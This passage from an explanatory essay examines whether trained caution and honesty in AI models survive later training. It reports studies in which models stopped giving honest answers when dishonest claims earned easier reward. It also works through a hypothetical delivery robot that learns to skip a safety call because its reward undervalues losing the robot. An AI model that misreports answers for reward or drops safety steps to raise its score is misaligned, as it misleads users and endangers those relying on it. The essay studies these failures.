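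A model may retain the information it needs for caution even after its behaviour changes. In one of the settings where Bottman and Oblomkov's models stopped being honest, a simple program that read the model's internal activity could still identify the true answer. This makes it more plausible that developers could restore honest behaviour, but it doesn't help the user who gets the wrong answer.

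Training caution first can also help it last. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles where it always got some reward for claiming that a statement followed from the given facts, while showing that it didn't follow took more work. At one low reward level for the honest answer, models trained at that level from the start gave the honest answer at most 47% of the time after 160 steps. When the researchers started with a high reward and then cut it to the same low level, the models still gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time in all three runs. They had become better at proving their answers during the high-reward phase, so honesty still earned a reasonable reward after the cut. These results don't show what would happen if later training gave no reward for honesty.

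Liang and colleagues' results raise the same question. Their model's rate of declining to answer was 52% after training on worked examples alone, but only 4% in the version trained without unanswerable questions. If that version had seen the same worked examples, the later training must have erased nearly all of the tendency to decline that they taught. But the researchers don't specify whether they also removed the unanswerable questions from the worked examples, so the model may never have learned to decline.

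Most of these training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Liu and colleagues found differences among commercial models that fit the view that training choices matter, but this evidence is only suggestive because we don't know how the companies trained their models.

### From answers to actions

An agent that has learned to say "I don't know" to a maths problem may still drive onto thin ice when it controls a robot. Declining to answer usually ends the exchange and changes nothing else. A robot has to notice the danger in the middle of a job and then wait, ask for help or find another route, each of which has drawbacks. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions during tasks, but they didn't then train it for something else.

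Training for long jobs could easily teach an agent to ask for help less. Suppose the makers retrain the delivery robot on real crossings. It scores 1 for a finished delivery and loses 0.01 for each call to the fisherman. If it crosses without calling, it falls through the ice one time in a thousand and scores nothing. Skipping the call saves 0.01 and loses about 0.001 on average, so the robot learns not to call. The fault is in the reward, which gives a sunken robot the same score as a missed delivery. If the makers subtracted 20 for each sunken robot, the robot would score higher on average by calling.

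Even then, the robot might not learn this. If it makes 500 crossings during training, the ice has about a 61% chance of never breaking, in which case every call will have looked like a waste of time. The makers could fix this by simulating accidents or by rewarding the robot for calling whenever it reaches the shore.

Both fixes require them to anticipate the ice. Shi and colleagues could make a maths problem unanswerable by deleting a number, but nobody can stage an accident they haven't imagined. The robot would have to generalise to unimagined dangers from the ones it has practised, and Zhou and colleagues' results on SQuAD show that such generalisation can fail badly even between two kinds of question.
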